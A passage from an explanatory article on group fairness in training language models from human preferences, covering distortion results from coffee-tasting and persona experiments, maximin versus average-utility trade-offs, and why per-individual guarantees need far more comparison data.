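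The first study tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 participants in a public tasting. The six groups were all participants and five groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each person in the training data, the learner saw one comparison generated from that person's ratings. In the second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group fared worst.

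| Method | Coffee | "Why is the sky blue?" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mixtures for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, one mixture for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mixture for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that learned one mixture for everyone raised average utility but lowered the utility of several groups. The worst-off group would have done better if everyone had received a coffee at random. This is the clearest case in these experiments of training that helps the average while harming a minority. Separate mixtures avoided this harm without lowering average utility, and they gave lower distortion than the alternatives for every group and for the population as a whole.

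The "sky" study shows the opposite danger, which is assuming that the untrained option is safe. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, so choosing at random served every kind of user badly.

Brodkey and colleagues call both studies exploratory. They chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, partly to include groups with unusual tastes. The worst-group figures therefore show what can happen to groups like these, and a different choice of groups could produce a larger or smaller gap.

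Distortion also differs from the measure maximin uses, because it compares each group's utility with the best that group could have had. A group that gets 0.8 when it could have had 0.9 has a distortion of about 1.13, while a group that gets 0.29 when it could have had 0.3 has a distortion of about 1.03. The first group does worse by this measure, though the second has much lower utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution makes a similar comparison and has the same weakness, which is that a group with poor options can look well served.

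*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes a model that adjusts its answers to weights the user chooses, such as 80 percent harmlessness and 20 percent helpfulness. Earlier methods of this type drew the training weights from a fixed distribution, and the resulting models did badly on some combinations. Lee and colleagues instead shift the distribution during training toward the combinations on which the current model does worst.

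They report the best set of trade-offs on most of their tasks, with the largest improvements in the combinations that earlier training had neglected. Training took about nine hours of graphics processor time, less than half as long as the fastest alternative. This is an encouraging use of a worst-case rule, but the rule applies to combinations of goals rather than to people. The combination that gets the most training may be one that nobody wants, and the method doesn't give a combination more training when more people want it.

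Adjusting answers to the user removes a conflict only when the answers mainly affect the person who asked. For example, a model can explain the sky's color differently to a child and a specialist. But whether to dam a river, or which way a car should swerve, is a single decision that affects several people, so designers still have to choose among maximin, total welfare and everyone's agreement.

### What groups can't show about individuals

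In the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, everyone in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction, so the group's average represented each member well. Real people in the same group differ in ways that an average hides. The researchers also gave the sorting procedure the number of groups, which developers usually wouldn't know. If a developer fitted two reward models to a population with five kinds of people, some people would be put in a group that didn't represent them, and training could raise that group's score while serving them worse.

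The survey experiments measure something further from individual welfare. If 60 percent of a country's people agree with a statement and 40 percent disagree, a model earns a perfect score by predicting those percentages. The score measures how accurately the model describes the country's opinions, not whether anyone there would find its answers useful. If two countries had the same opinions, the same predictions would earn the same score for both, even if people were contented in one and miserable in the other.

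Developers could try to avoid the problem by making groups smaller. The guarantee that Brodkey and colleagues prove shows what this would cost. When they learn by testing the current model's answers against alternatives, the main part of the possible error for a group is proportional to

√( (m − 1) × H / (T × p) )

where *m* is the number of possible answers, *T* is the number of people who each supply one comparison, *p* is the group's share of the population, and *H* grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Having many groups is therefore cheap by itself, but having small ones is expensive. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population needs ten times as many comparisons in total as a group that makes up 10 percent, for the same accuracy.

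In the extreme case where each group is one person, T × p equals 1 however many people take part, because each person supplies only one comparison. The possible error is then so large that the guarantee is meaningless. To apply maximin to individuals, developers would need much more information about each person, or would have to assume that similar people want the same things, which may well be least accurate for the worst-off person.
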